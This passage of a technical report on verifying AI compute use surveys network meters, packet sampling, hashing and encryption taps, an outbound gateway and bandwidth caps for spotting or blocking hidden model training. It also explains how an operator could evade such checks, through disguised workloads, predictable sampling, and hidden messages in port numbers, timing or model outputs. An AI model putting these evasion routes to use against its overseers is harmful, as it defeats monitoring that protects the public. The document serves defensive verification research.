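2. For each pair of GPUs, it looks for abrupt changes in the time between flows and uses them to divide the traffic into training steps.
3. If all of a pair's flows within a step are the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. If the sizes vary, it labels the pair as data parallelism.
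4. It corrects the labels. If A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.

From one minute of traffic, the system found 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people running the jobs. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the system labeled 96 percent of pairs correctly before its last step and 100 percent after it. Its timeline for another 1,024-GPU job was within 0.3 percent of the job's own records.

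With such a timeline, a verifier could count the steps in the earlier example of a declared 10,000-step run directly, instead of inferring them from the total bytes. But Jiang and colleagues tested only training jobs, and none of the customers was trying to hide anything. The method assumes that every group of communicating GPUs is training a model, so it might wrongly divide a serving system's traffic into training steps too.

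#### Evidence from other signals

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses RDMA traffic to distinguish training from serving. The experiments that do distinguish them measure the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings per second of quantities such as power, temperature and memory use from the GPU's own sensors and counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable to get readings that the operator's software cannot falsify. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe but gave the detector only examples of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else.

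| Study | Data | Main result | Unfamiliar workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | At least 99.4% on a new type of GPU; 43–87% on the hardest new disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings, each 5 seconds long | 97% accuracy on new models | 48–88% on the hardest new disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
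| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | Flagged all permitted work of a type missing from its examples |

These detectors work well on new models and new hardware, but less well against new disguises, which a verifier has to expect from an operator that wants to cheat.

The accuracy figures may not apply to network traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training was easiest to recognize during the optimizer update, when the GPU applies the gradients to the model's parameters. That calculation happens inside the GPU, so a network meter might not detect it. But a network meter would detect gradient exchanges between servers, which none of the studies could use because two used only one GPU and the third used at most eight in one server. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, disguised training on several GPUs was easier to catch than on one, with detection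 rates of at least 99.6 percent.

*NVBleed* (2025) used timing on NVLink connections between GPUs for a different task, identifying which of 18 programs was running, and got weaker results. Its best F1 scores, which reflect both missed and mistaken identifications, ranged from 73 to 89 percent depending on the machine and number of GPUs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use, but it relies on modeled workloads.

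Kimpson's approach might suit a network meter best. The verifier would record the traffic of each declared workload on the operator's own cluster, then look for traffic that doesn't match the recordings. Scher and Thiergart also think classification becomes more feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the operator's code, because the verifier can then collect correctly labeled examples. However, the recordings must include every permitted workload and no hidden training. In Kimpson's tests, leaving out a permitted workload could cause constant alarms. If the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could later miss hidden training. A network meter would probably also need new recordings whenever the operator changed its software.

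A classifier would also need readings for each connection, many times a second. On the Ethernet AI cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), one-minute readings smoothed out bursts in traffic, and the researchers could not assign the switches' combined byte counts to individual jobs.

### How fast software on the card can look at packets

Software can read the fields that eSwitch rules cannot match and keep any records a verifier wants. *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs* (Haryachyy, 2026) measured how many packets the BlueField-3's 16 Arm cores could check against a list of filtering rules using VPP, an open-source packet processor. A separate server generated the traffic.

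On a 100-gigabit port, the cores kept up with a full link when frames were 256 bytes or longer. A full link carries about 45 million packets per second (Mpps) at 256 bytes, by calculation. The cores reached 52 Mpps with 128-byte frames and about 59 Mpps, or 41 percent of the link's speed, with 64-byte frames. If all 16 cores shared the work, each 64-byte packet took about 580 clock cycles.

Most of that time may have gone to moving packets through the program. In a similar test on a server's processor, Haryachyy's *Tuning a VPP Data Plane to 100GbE Line Rate* found that VPP used about 346 cycles per packet, mostly for its own overhead rather than matching rules. A simpler set of rules would therefore save little time.

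The DPA has many more threads than the Arm cores, but each is much weaker. *Demystifying Datapath Accelerator Enhanced Off-path SmartNIC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on a BlueField-3 with two 200-gigabit ports, and compared both with a server's processor. The whole DPA performed 4.7 times fewer integer multiplications per second than the Arm cores and 7.5 times fewer than the server's processor. A single DPA thread was up to 26 times slower than a core of either. The software allowed only 190 of the DPA's 256 threads to run at once, a limit that Kozlyuk (2026) still lists in a talk on filtering attack traffic.

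All three processors could send or receive 1-kilobyte packets at the full 400 gigabits per second, but none could do so with 64-byte packets. The DPA reached full speed only when it kept packets in the memory of the Arm cores or the server. When it used its own memory, it received about 50 gigabits per second.

The DPA benefits from sitting next to the packet pipeline. For simple tasks it responded faster than the other processors, and it could synchronize clocks up to 2.3 times as precisely. That precision could help a verifier combine readings from several ports. But its delay rose quickly when a program read more of each packet or made many memory lookups, so it suits reading headers and recording times better than examining data.

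#### Why the Arm result does not scale to 400 gigabits

The packet rates look encouraging. A busy 400-gigabit link carries at most about 47 million large RoCE packets and acknowledgments per second, slightly fewer than the number of 128-byte frames Haryachyy's filter handled per second.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. If every packet passes through the Arm cores' memory, the card writes it there on arrival and reads it on departure. At 400 gigabits per second in one direction, this takes 800 gigabits per second of memory bandwidth. Chang and colleagues measured only 610 gigabits per second for reading. Two memory channels at the speed listed in *Battle of the BlueFields* (2023), 5,600 million transfers per second, have a theoretical maximum of about 717. More cores would not help, because that study found that 16 threads used at most 5 or 6 percent more memory bandwidth than eight.

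A well-written program can avoid some of this memory traffic because the card can place new packets directly in the Arm cores' 16-megabyte shared cache. This may explain why Chen and colleagues could run simple programs, such as one that swapped each packet's addresses and sent it back, at full speed. But at 400 gigabits per second, the cache fills in about a third of a millisecond. If the software fell further behind than that during a 9-millisecond gradient exchange, packets would spill into main memory just when traffic was heaviest.

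An inline meter on a training network must also handle both directions at once. This would raise the total load to 1,600 gigabits per second, of which 800 would have to reach the Arm cores through a channel that Chang and colleagues assume can carry 400.

Training traffic is also hard to divide among the cores. To keep packets in order, a card normally sends all of a connection's packets to the same core. In Haryachyy's test, each core handled about 3.7 Mpps on average, but a single busy queue pair could produce 12 Mpps. To keep each core within its average rate, the operator would need to spread that traffic over at least four equally busy queue pairs in each direction, and more if the card assigned several of them to one core.

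Finally, the detour to the Arm cores adds delay. Chen and colleagues report that the card's internal switch adds about 500 nanoseconds. If a packet crosses the switch in both directions, the delay is about 1 microsecond before the software does any work. That is twice the half microsecond that the disturbance budget allows for a card at each end of a path.

### Letting hardware handle every packet

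A more practical design keeps the packets in the eSwitch and gives the software only a small part of the information. Engineers already use this approach for network security. In a system NVIDIA describes, the Arm cores run Suricata, an open-source program for detecting attacks. Once Suricata no longer needs to inspect a connection, the hardware forwards the remaining packets without sending them through Suricata. NVIDIA says the hardware does this at line rate but gives no measurement.

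Chang and colleagues use the term "sifting" for running checks that need little computation on every packet, and more demanding checks only on the packets that remain. When they modeled their attack detector with a recording of 30.6 million packets, 99.99 percent of them never left the eSwitch.

Attack detectors can divert suspicious packets to software, and DOCA Flow also supports this. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, packets that match no hardware rule can go to the Arm cores, which then return them to the hardware. This is risky for RDMA. If only the first packets of a new connection took the detour, packets could arrive out of order, and classic RoCE would treat this as packet loss. The eSwitch should therefore forward every original packet immediately and send only copies to the software.

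A meter of this kind could combine three sources of information:

- **Counters** record every packet and byte by address, queue pair and operation code.
- **Samples** give the software a random selection of packets, with all their header fields.
- **Exceptions** are copies of packets that match no declared connection. The eSwitch should limit their rate so that an operator cannot overload the software with them.

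#### A worked example: one packet in 1,000

Suppose a card samples one packet in 1,000 on a full 800-gigabit link. With 4,096 bytes of data per packet, about 24 million packets pass each second in each direction, so the software receives about 24,000 copies per second per direction. Acknowledgments could double that, to about 96,000 copies per second across both directions.

Processing the sampled packets at 580 cycles each would take about 2.6 percent of one BlueField-3 Arm core. Even a program that did ten times as much work on each packet would need only about a quarter of a core. Copying the sampled packets in full would use about 1.6 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and copying only their headers would use far less. With sampling, the load would stay low even if the operator switched to packets with 256 bytes of data, because the sampled data packets would take only about 16 percent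 of a core.

The cost of sampling is uncertainty. Suppose 5 percent of the data packets belong to a class that no hardware rule can match, such as those with a storage program's own header inside the data. If *p* is the class's true share and *n* the number of sampled packets, the standard error of the estimated share is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true share. The table shows this range for one direction of the link.

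| Measuring time | Packets sampled | Packets from the class | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 240 | 12 | 2.2–7.8% |
| 1 second | 24,000 | 1,200 | 4.7–5.3% |
| 1 minute | 1.4 million | 72,000 | 4.96–5.04% |
| 1 hour | 86 million | 4.3 million | 4.995–5.005% |

The eSwitch counts the total number of packets exactly, so the verifier can multiply that total by the estimated share to estimate the number of packets in the class. After a minute, this estimate would be within about 1 percent of the true number, but within a single gradient exchange it would be too rough to be useful.

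Small transfers can escape a sample entirely. The chance of catching at least one of *m* packets is

1 − 0.999ᵐ

Randomly sampling one packet in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one packet from a 4-megabyte transfer, which has about 1,000 packets. For a 19-megabyte transfer, the chance is 99 percent. One sampled packet is enough to reveal an undeclared connection, but not hidden data within a declared one.

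These calculations assume that the card selects packets at random. If it copied exactly every thousandth packet, an operator might be able to predict which packets it would copy and send hidden data in the others. The calculations also assume that the software receives every copy, so the verifier should compare the software's count with a hardware count of the copies sent.

#### Getting more from each header

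Software can use sequence numbers to count the packets it did not sample. On classic RoCE, each packet of a write is numbered one higher than the packet before it. If two sampled packets from a connection are numbered 5,000 and 6,200, the sender must have sent 1,200 new packets after the first, including the second. The number has 24 bits, so it returns to zero after about 16.8 million packets. The software would typically see about 16,800 samples in that time, so it could easily keep track of the resets. Retransmitted packets reuse their old numbers, so subtracting the total of new packets from the hardware count would also give the number of retransmissions.

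The eSwitch could also use operation codes to choose which packets to copy. In an RDMA write, the first packet has an extension header with the length of the whole message. If the card copied only these first packets, the software could record the time, size and destination of every write without seeing the other packets. With 1-megabyte messages on a full 800-gigabit link, this would produce about 93,000 copies per second in each direction, about as many as the sampling design produces in total. An operator that sent mostly single-packet messages could raise this rate to 24 million copies per second, so the card would have to switch to sampling when there were too many copies.

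This record would contain much of the information Jiang and colleagues used to reconstruct training jobs. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would be enough to distinguish training from serving.

The final classifier could run on the verifier's own computer rather than on the card. In *SSM inference on BlueField-3*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Vickson asked about running a neural network on the card's Arm cores. The reply called the cores suitable only for small models or simple filtering and recommended using the server's GPU, but a verifier could not rely on that GPU because the operator controls it. The Arm cores could summarize each connection's traffic and send the summaries to the verifier's computer. That computer would have seconds to classify them, because the detectors in the GPU experiments make one decision for several seconds of data, not one for each packet.

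## Hashing, encrypting or copying the contents of packets

Counters and headers show which servers exchanged data, when and how much. But training two different models of the same size can produce nearly identical traffic patterns, so a verifier needs evidence of the numbers inside the packets to tell which model the cluster trained.

### Recording now and checking later

A tap can send the verifier hashes of the contents to check later against data the operator has kept, so the verifier does not have to read the contents as they pass. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the verifier pick some hashes at random and that the operator feed the matching data into a small group of isolated computers inside its own data center. These computers would confirm the hashes and repeat the declared computation, so the data would never leave the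 building.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in 1,000, however much traffic the cluster produces.

Repeating the computation is harder, because a hash changes completely if a single bit differs, and GPUs round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on several types of NVIDIA GPU. The outputs matched to the last bit when the runs used the same software, number format, type of GPU, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and division of the model among GPUs. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the settings that must match rarely change, so the operator's main extra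 work would be logging the batch size. The experiments covered only models answering prompts, so it remains unclear whether a verifier could reproduce a training run's gradients as exactly.

The later check must also divide the data into the same pieces the tap used. This is awkward with RDMA because retransmitted packets pass the tap twice, and under MRC each cable carries only some of a connection's packets. A tap could hash each packet's data separately and leave out the repeats, but it would produce far more hashes.

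### An interlock on the data path

In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose giving AI chips a small, auditable "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one version, this processor controls an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter the chip, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip or know how it works.

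The interlock can read data before encrypting it for the network. It also controls the encryption keys, which the guarantee processors set up in four main steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will communicate.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority to approve the connections.
3. It generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends this key, itself encrypted, to the approved partners.
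4. The partners load the key into their own encryption hardware and use it to decrypt the data they receive.

A device outside the declared group never receives the key, so it cannot read the traffic. If an outside authority approves the connections, it also gets a record of how the operator has arranged the cluster. Each device uses one key for all its partners because AI chips often send the same data to many others. As a result, an attacker who breaks into one device could read or forge messages from every device that sends to it. Switches that add up gradients on the way would need keys too.

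Petrie and Aarne describe four possible positions for the interlock: on the AI chip itself, on a small separate chip beside it, in its high-bandwidth memory, or in a separate network device. An interlock closer to the chip must run faster, because the chip exchanges far more data with its own memory than with other GPUs. The table gives their figures for NVIDIA's H100 GPU and adds a 400-gigabit link, calculated by the same method. The last column gives the estimated share of the GPU's computing power needed to encrypt the data, at about 75 operations per byte.

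| Connection | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 | 3% |
| PCIe, toward the network card | 128 | 0.5% |
| 400-gigabit link, one direction | 50 | 0.2% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might need less. They still show why an interlock is much easier to build at the network card than at the memory. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card promising for existing clusters because an operator can replace it without changing the AI chip. But large cloud companies have built their own network hardware and security systems around these cards, and replacing those would be costly. An interlock at the network card would also miss the NVLink traffic.

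### A gateway for traffic that leaves the cluster

Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device is a more detailed design, but it is for north-south traffic. It would prevent an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. Hashing alone can't do this, because an operator could hide a message in details that the hashes don't cover. For example, software can send one bit per connection by choosing between two port numbers. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes per day.

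The gateway stands between the cluster and the point where the operator decrypts traffic from the internet. It handles outgoing packets in five steps:

1. **Prepare random numbers.** The operator's device and the verifier's device each commit to a number before revealing it, then combine the two. Neither side can control the result. They do this in bulk beforehand, so packets do not have to wait.
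2. **Rewrite the headers.** The gateway replaces port numbers and other freely chosen fields with the random numbers and sets padding to zero. It keeps about 200 bytes of records per connection so that it can translate the replies.
3. **Release packets on a schedule.** It holds the packets in a buffer and sends them out at fixed times, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
4. **Hash the payloads.** It computes one hash for each agreed group of packets.
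5. **Send the hashes to the verifier.** An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recompute the hashes to check that nothing else is leaking out.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can check what those processors send. But the gateway cannot remove messages hidden in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, even if the verifier repeated the computation. With 200,000 busy GPUs, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact recomputation, as in their experiments, could prevent most of this leakage.

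The design targets 100-gigabit links and adds gateways to handle more links. Its only test so far is a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,600 of one link's speed. Cankaya and colleagues say the setup still needs empirical validation. They point out that other researchers have built a device that rewrites headers at 100 gigabits per second, so the gap is probably due more to the slow test software than to the design. But nobody appears to have run all five steps together at full speed.

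#### Why the holding buffer does not suit RDMA

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a buffer holds packets for 10 milliseconds. This delay is harmless for a chatbot, because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. The whole answer arrives slightly later, but at the same pace.

A 10-millisecond buffer has to hold 500 megabytes on a full 400-gigabit link and a gigabyte on a full 800-gigabit link. The memory is affordable, but the delay is about a thousand times a normal round trip of 10 microseconds. In the eight-GPU gradient exchange, each of the 14 rounds needs data from the round before, so holding every message for 10 milliseconds would make the exchange take about 149 milliseconds instead of 9.

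Packet loss would also reduce goodput more. At least 120,000 packets would be in flight on each link, and classic RoCE might have to resend all of them after a single loss. One loss per million packets would reduce goodput to 89 percent by the formula for go-back-N recovery, compared with 99.99 percent at the normal round trip.

A buffer short enough to fit the disturbance budget could not disguise bursts that last for milliseconds. The budget allows each device about half a microsecond of delay, enough to hold six large packets at 400 gigabits per second. On east-west links, a meter should therefore forward the original packets immediately and work on a copy.

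### Three ways to handle payloads at full speed

#### Encryption engines in the network card

Encryption is the most mature of the three methods. AES-GCM, a common encryption scheme, combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits. The stream does not depend on the data, so the card can compute it in advance and add almost no delay. A second calculation produces a tag that reveals any later change to the data, and the card can send the tag separately.

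The best measurement above 200 gigabits per second comes from AMD's own test of its Salina card, in which turning on encryption reduced throughput by 2 percent. Petrie and Aarne cite network cards that offer inline encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, but this is a rated speed, not a measured one.

Encryption controls who can read the data but doesn't give the verifier a record to check later. An operator who knows the key could construct different data with the same AES-GCM tag. The tags can therefore replace hashes as evidence only if the key stays inside hardware that the operator cannot read, as in the FlexHEG design.

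A tap can hash encrypted data, but the hashes can be checked later only if someone has kept the key. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that most AI clusters do not encrypt traffic between chips, and where they do, the server usually holds the key and can save it. In confidential computing, however, the hardware hides keys even from the operator. NVIDIA is extending this to more of its products, so keys may be unavailable more often.

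#### Hashing in programmable hardware

Hashing has the weakest evidence at these speeds. Both Cankaya and colleagues' paper and Cankaya's note on taps propose running the SHA-3 hash function on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. Their figure of about 410 gigabits per second is the cited speed of one hashing circuit, about 34 gigabits per second, multiplied by 12. The 12 circuits would fill roughly 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000. Reading the packet headers as well would bring the total to less than 25 percent.

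Multiplying one core's hashing speed by the number of cores is reasonable if the cores can work on separate pieces of data. A core takes about 0.96 microseconds to hash 4,096 bytes, and a full 400-gigabit link delivers a packet of that size every 84 nanoseconds, so 12 cores taking packets in turn can just keep up. But a single hash over one long message has to run on one core, which limits it to 34 gigabits per second. The meter would have to hash packets or small groups of packets separately, then hash the list of results if the verifier wanted one value for the whole message.

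Hashing the traffic on an 800-gigabit link in both directions would take 48 cores, or about half of the same FPGA. That leaves some room for the rest of the meter, but the estimate covers only the hashing circuits, and moving 1,600 gigabits per second into and around the chip may be harder. In his June 2026 working paper, Cankaya calls high-speed hashing on FPGAs mostly solved as a research problem but knows of no commercial product that does it. No one seems to have published a measurement at 200 gigabits per second or more.

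#### Passive optical copies

An optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fiber into a second fiber. It has no electronics, adds practically no delay and cannot drop individual packets, but it can leave too little light for the receiver at the other end. A splitter that sends half the light each way reduces the signal on each side by about 3 decibels (dB).

In 2024, the fiber maker Corning published tests of 13 transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light) at 400 gigabits per second. Each sent data through a 50:50 splitter and fiber half as long as its rated reach. All 13 passed, and their signals could have lost another 4.3 to 9.1 dB before the link failed. One received signal was less than a third as strong as the Ethernet standard requires, but it arrived without bit errors.

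Corning sells these splitters, and its test links had fewer connectors than many real ones. It allows for up to 0.6 dB of loss per extra connection, so most of the margin would remain after adding a few. But a large cluster has tens of thousands of links, and the weakest ones matter most. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers that show a wide spread in received light, including a tail of weak links. A splitter that diverts 10 percent of the light weakens the signal on the original link by about 0.5 dB, and he expects even this to cause measurably more failures across a fleet. He therefore prefers splitters that divert only 5 percent where feasible, although the copy is then harder to read.

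The next generation of links will make this worse. At 56 billion symbols per second on each fiber, the rate Cankaya uses for current 400-gigabit links, a good conventional receiver can barely read a copy that gets 10 percent of the light, and a 5 percent copy needs a more sensitive type of receiver. At twice that rate, the best conventional receiver he found needs about three times as much light, so the copy would have to be amplified. Many short links also use multimode fiber, which he considers unsuitable for passive splitting with current technology. In June 2026, he still listed passive splitting at these symbol rates under realistic conditions as an open question, and said Amodo was working on it.

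Copper cables, common inside racks, cannot be split passively. A device in the cable would have to read the electrical signal and send it on, which takes about 60 nanoseconds with current hardware. That delay is well within the half-microsecond limit for a link between network cards. However, the device's maker would have to add an output for the copy.

| Method | Best result above 200 Gb/s | Basis | What the verifier gains |
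|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption engine | 767 Gb/s | AMD's test | Control over who can read the data |
| SHA-3 on an FPGA | 410 Gb/s | Calculated from one 34 Gb/s core | A fingerprint to check later |
| Optical splitter | 400 Gb/s | Corning's test | A full copy, which another device must process |

An east-west meter could combine the last two methods, with a splitter that copies the light and an FPGA that hashes the copy.

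### How much data someone has to keep

A full 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a complete copy of one direction takes up 4.3 petabytes per day. The table compares this with smaller records, using 32-byte hashes and packets that each carry 4,096 bytes of data.

| Record of one direction | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.3 PB per day | 8.6 PB per day |
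| One hash per packet | 33 TB per day | 66 TB per day |
| One hash per 256 packets (about 1 MB) | 130 GB per day | 260 GB per day |
| Random 1 in 10,000 sample of the traffic | 430 GB per day | 860 GB per day |

The hashes are small enough for the verifier to store, but they are useful only if the operator can produce the original data. At the price Cankaya and colleagues give, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing one day of traffic from one full link would cost about €77,000. A cluster with 10,000 such links, each busy a quarter of the time, would need about €190 million of new drives every day.

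North-south traffic is far smaller. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving users would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, less than one 400-gigabit link can carry, even with wasteful formatting around every token. Storing a year of this traffic would take about €22.5 million of drives, which they estimate is under 1 percent of the data center's cost. Cankaya also thinks a verifier could hash all traffic between the GPUs and the cluster's storage, since the operator could keep the files involved until the check is over.

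For gradients, the operator would have to regenerate the data exactly, or the verifier would have to accept a sample. If the tap stores the sampled numbers instead of a hash, the verifier could also accept a recomputation that differs only by small rounding errors. One 28-terabyte drive could hold about two months of samples from one direction of a full link. The samples would contain the operator's secrets, so they would have to stay inside the data center under the control of both sides.

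#### Sampling the links between servers

In their gateway paper, Cankaya and colleagues promise separate work on east-west taps. The fullest account so far appears to be Cankaya's note on taps, last updated in April 2026. It describes a unit of 256 GPUs whose links to the rest of the cluster can carry about 205 terabits per second in total. Capturing all of this traffic is infeasible, and tapping only some of the links would leave gaps that an operator could use. He proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one fiber at a time, at random, to an FPGA.

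At a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000, the FPGA would record about 20 gigabits per second on average. It would still have to receive 400 gigabits per second while connected to a fiber, but it could discard about 95 percent of that data. Cankaya estimates from component prices that the equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's $12 million price. The cost would be higher if the operator had to replace transceivers.

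Even such a small sample could quickly reveal a hidden training run. Suppose an operator secretly trained the small eight-GPU model, and the taps sampled its traffic in random 1-megabyte pieces. The eight cards send 3,584 pieces per training step, so the chance of capturing at least one is about 30 percent in one step and 97 percent over ten.

The verifier would then have to determine whether the captured numbers belong to a declared job. A gradient is just a long list of numbers, so the verifier would have to search a whole training run for a match, which would take enormous effort. Cankaya therefore suggests that the operator label every transfer with its job, training step and position in the model. The verifier would recompute only that part of the declared job, and a hidden run's gradients would not match the result, whatever label the operator gave them.

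## Blocking or limiting traffic

A gate deliberately delays or drops some of the operator's packets, unlike counting, sampling and hashing, which leave them unchanged. The verifier therefore has to stop forbidden traffic without harming permitted training on the same links. The harm depends mostly on how the network cards respond to delayed or dropped packets.

### Four kinds of gate

An admission gate allows or blocks a connection when a job sets it up. A shaper slows a sender to an agreed rate, and a policer drops packets above a limit. A cut-off ends a running job. The table lists these four controls in order of risk to training.

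| Gate | Where it acts | Response of classic RoCE | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | List of approved connections in the eSwitch | Retries, then reports an error | A job starts late |
| Shaping | Sending card | Requests wait in the send queue | Training steps take longer |
| Policing | Meter in the eSwitch or an inline box | Resends everything after each gap | Throughput collapses |
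| Cut-off | Drop rule in the eSwitch, or a switch port | Retries, then reports an error | The job crashes |

**Admission** needs only a list of approved server pairs and a final rule that drops all other traffic. If a job tries to use a connection not on the list, its first packets get no answer and the training software reports an error before the first step runs. Jobs already running continue normally. The list controls which servers communicate, but not how much they send.

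Approvals also have to be fast, because jobs open new connections whenever they replace a broken server. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have a failure about every five hours. The verifier could approve spare servers in advance so that the job doesn't have to wait.

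**Shaping** works best in the sending card. The card fetches data from GPU memory more slowly, which avoids losing or reordering packets. But a ring AllReduce runs only as fast as its slowest link. If a shaper limited one of the eight cards in the earlier example to 200 gigabits per second, the gradient exchange would take about 18 milliseconds for all eight instead of 9.

Limiting traffic is harder for an inline box, because the packets have already left the card. With the same limit, about 224 megabytes would pile up in the box during one exchange. The box would need enough memory to hold this data, or it would have to send pause frames. It could also mark packets as if the network were congested, so that DCQCN slows the sender, though the sender's rate would probably swing above and below the limit.

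**Policing** is easy for the hardware. In the eSwitch, as Chang and colleagues describe it, a meter measures the rate of traffic that matches a rule and marks packets above the threshold red. A second table then handles red and green packets differently. They estimate that this takes 267 of the eSwitch's 400 gigabits per second of memory bandwidth when the link is full of the smallest frames. With large RoCE packets, the same calculation gives about 5 gigabits per second.

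The trouble starts when the second table drops the red packets. Suppose a card sends at 400 gigabits per second and the limit is 396, so the policer drops 1 percent of the packets. With 122 packets in flight, the formula for go-back-N recovery gives

1 / (1 + 0.01 × 122) = 45%

A limit 1 percent below the sender's rate would cut useful throughput by more than half. The sender would not slow down to fit the limit, because DCQCN responds to congestion notifications and a policer that only drops packets does not trigger them. Retransmitted packets would also count toward the limit.

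The formula assumes that losses are scattered. A policer usually lets a short burst through and then drops several packets in a row, and go-back-N can repair a run of losses with one round of resending. Less data would therefore be resent than the formula predicts, but this would not reduce the stalls, which caused most of the slowdown in Dong and colleagues' measurements.

MRC resends only the missing packets, which makes policing less destructive, but in Araujo and colleagues' test it still reached only about a third of the intended throughput at 1 percent loss. A policer on one of a card's ports could also make MRC avoid that port and push traffic onto the others, where the limit might not apply. A gate on training traffic should therefore pace the sender or refuse the connection, and drop packets only when the verifier wants the traffic to stop completely.

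**Cutting off** a job takes one rule that drops all its packets. The sending cards time out and resend. With NCCL's default settings, a timeout of 4.3 seconds and seven retries, the connections fail after roughly half a minute. The job then crashes and must restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. If the verifier notices a mistake and removes the rule within that half minute, the connections can recover and the job loses only the time it spent waiting.

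### Rate limits on a shared card

Network cards already have rate limits, which cloud companies use to divide a card among customers. *Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) tested these limits on BlueField-3 cards in two servers, with several containers (isolated software environments on one machine) sharing each card. The researchers limited one container to 4 gigabits per second and gave it a 10 percent weight in sharing the link. Its traffic fell to the limit, and the other two containers used the freed capacity.

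They then applied the same settings to a container that was heavily using the card's internal resources. The neighboring containers still had 73.4 percent less bandwidth than normal. The settings limit the bytes a container sends, but a container can overload the card's shared caches and processing stages while sending little data. In other tests, heavy contention made a card send more than 40,000 pause frames.

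A bandwidth limit on one job therefore does not guarantee normal speed for other jobs on the same card. This also makes disputes over a gate harder to settle, because an operator could blame the gate for a slowdown that another job caused. The problem may be smaller in training clusters, where a large job usually has whole servers to itself. The test network was also far slower than a modern AI cluster's, and the container reached only about 27 gigabits per second without contention.

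Kim and colleagues set their limits with ordinary Linux commands. An operator could undo those limits just as easily, so a verifier would need to set them from the card's Arm cores.

### Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

A much lower limit could slow training sharply while still allowing serving, without inspecting the traffic. Training moves gradients, while serving a text model mostly moves text, which is far smaller. One copy of the gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes 2.8 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and 13 days at 1 megabit per second.

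Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of about 128 chips. Chips within a pod keep their fast connections, but each pod can exchange only about 1 megabit per second with the outside, in each direction. They base the figure on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters:

- **Training:** each pod has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so this requires 131 gigabytes per second each way.
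- **Serving:** a pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second, and 17 bits are enough to identify each token. This requires 85 kilobytes per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. The proposed cap equals 125 kilobytes per second, slightly more than serving needs.

The cap avoids the packet budget that constrains other meters, because at 1 megabit per second only about 30 large packets pass each second. The hard part is proving that data can't leave the pod another way. Ruling out extra cables would require inspectors and cameras, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals, in case someone hides a transmitter inside.

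Loading the Llama model into a pod through the cap would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow full speed periodically, for instance every 48 hours, using a physical switch whose position a camera can see. An operator could exchange gradients during these openings, but a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps between openings, and in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite, exchanges were at most 500 steps apart. A gate could also open only to incoming traffic, which would let a new model in but no gradients out.

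The cap would also restrict some legitimate serving. Systems that send KV caches from one group of GPUs to another would have to keep both groups in the same pod. Text would have to leave the pod in compact form. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for 100,000 GPUs, which includes wasteful formatting around every token, works out to about 51 megabytes per second for 128 GPUs, or 400 times the cap. The operator could add this formatting outside the pod. Images and video might still exceed the cap, and Scher and Thiergart suggest reserving some pods for them and watching those pods more closely.

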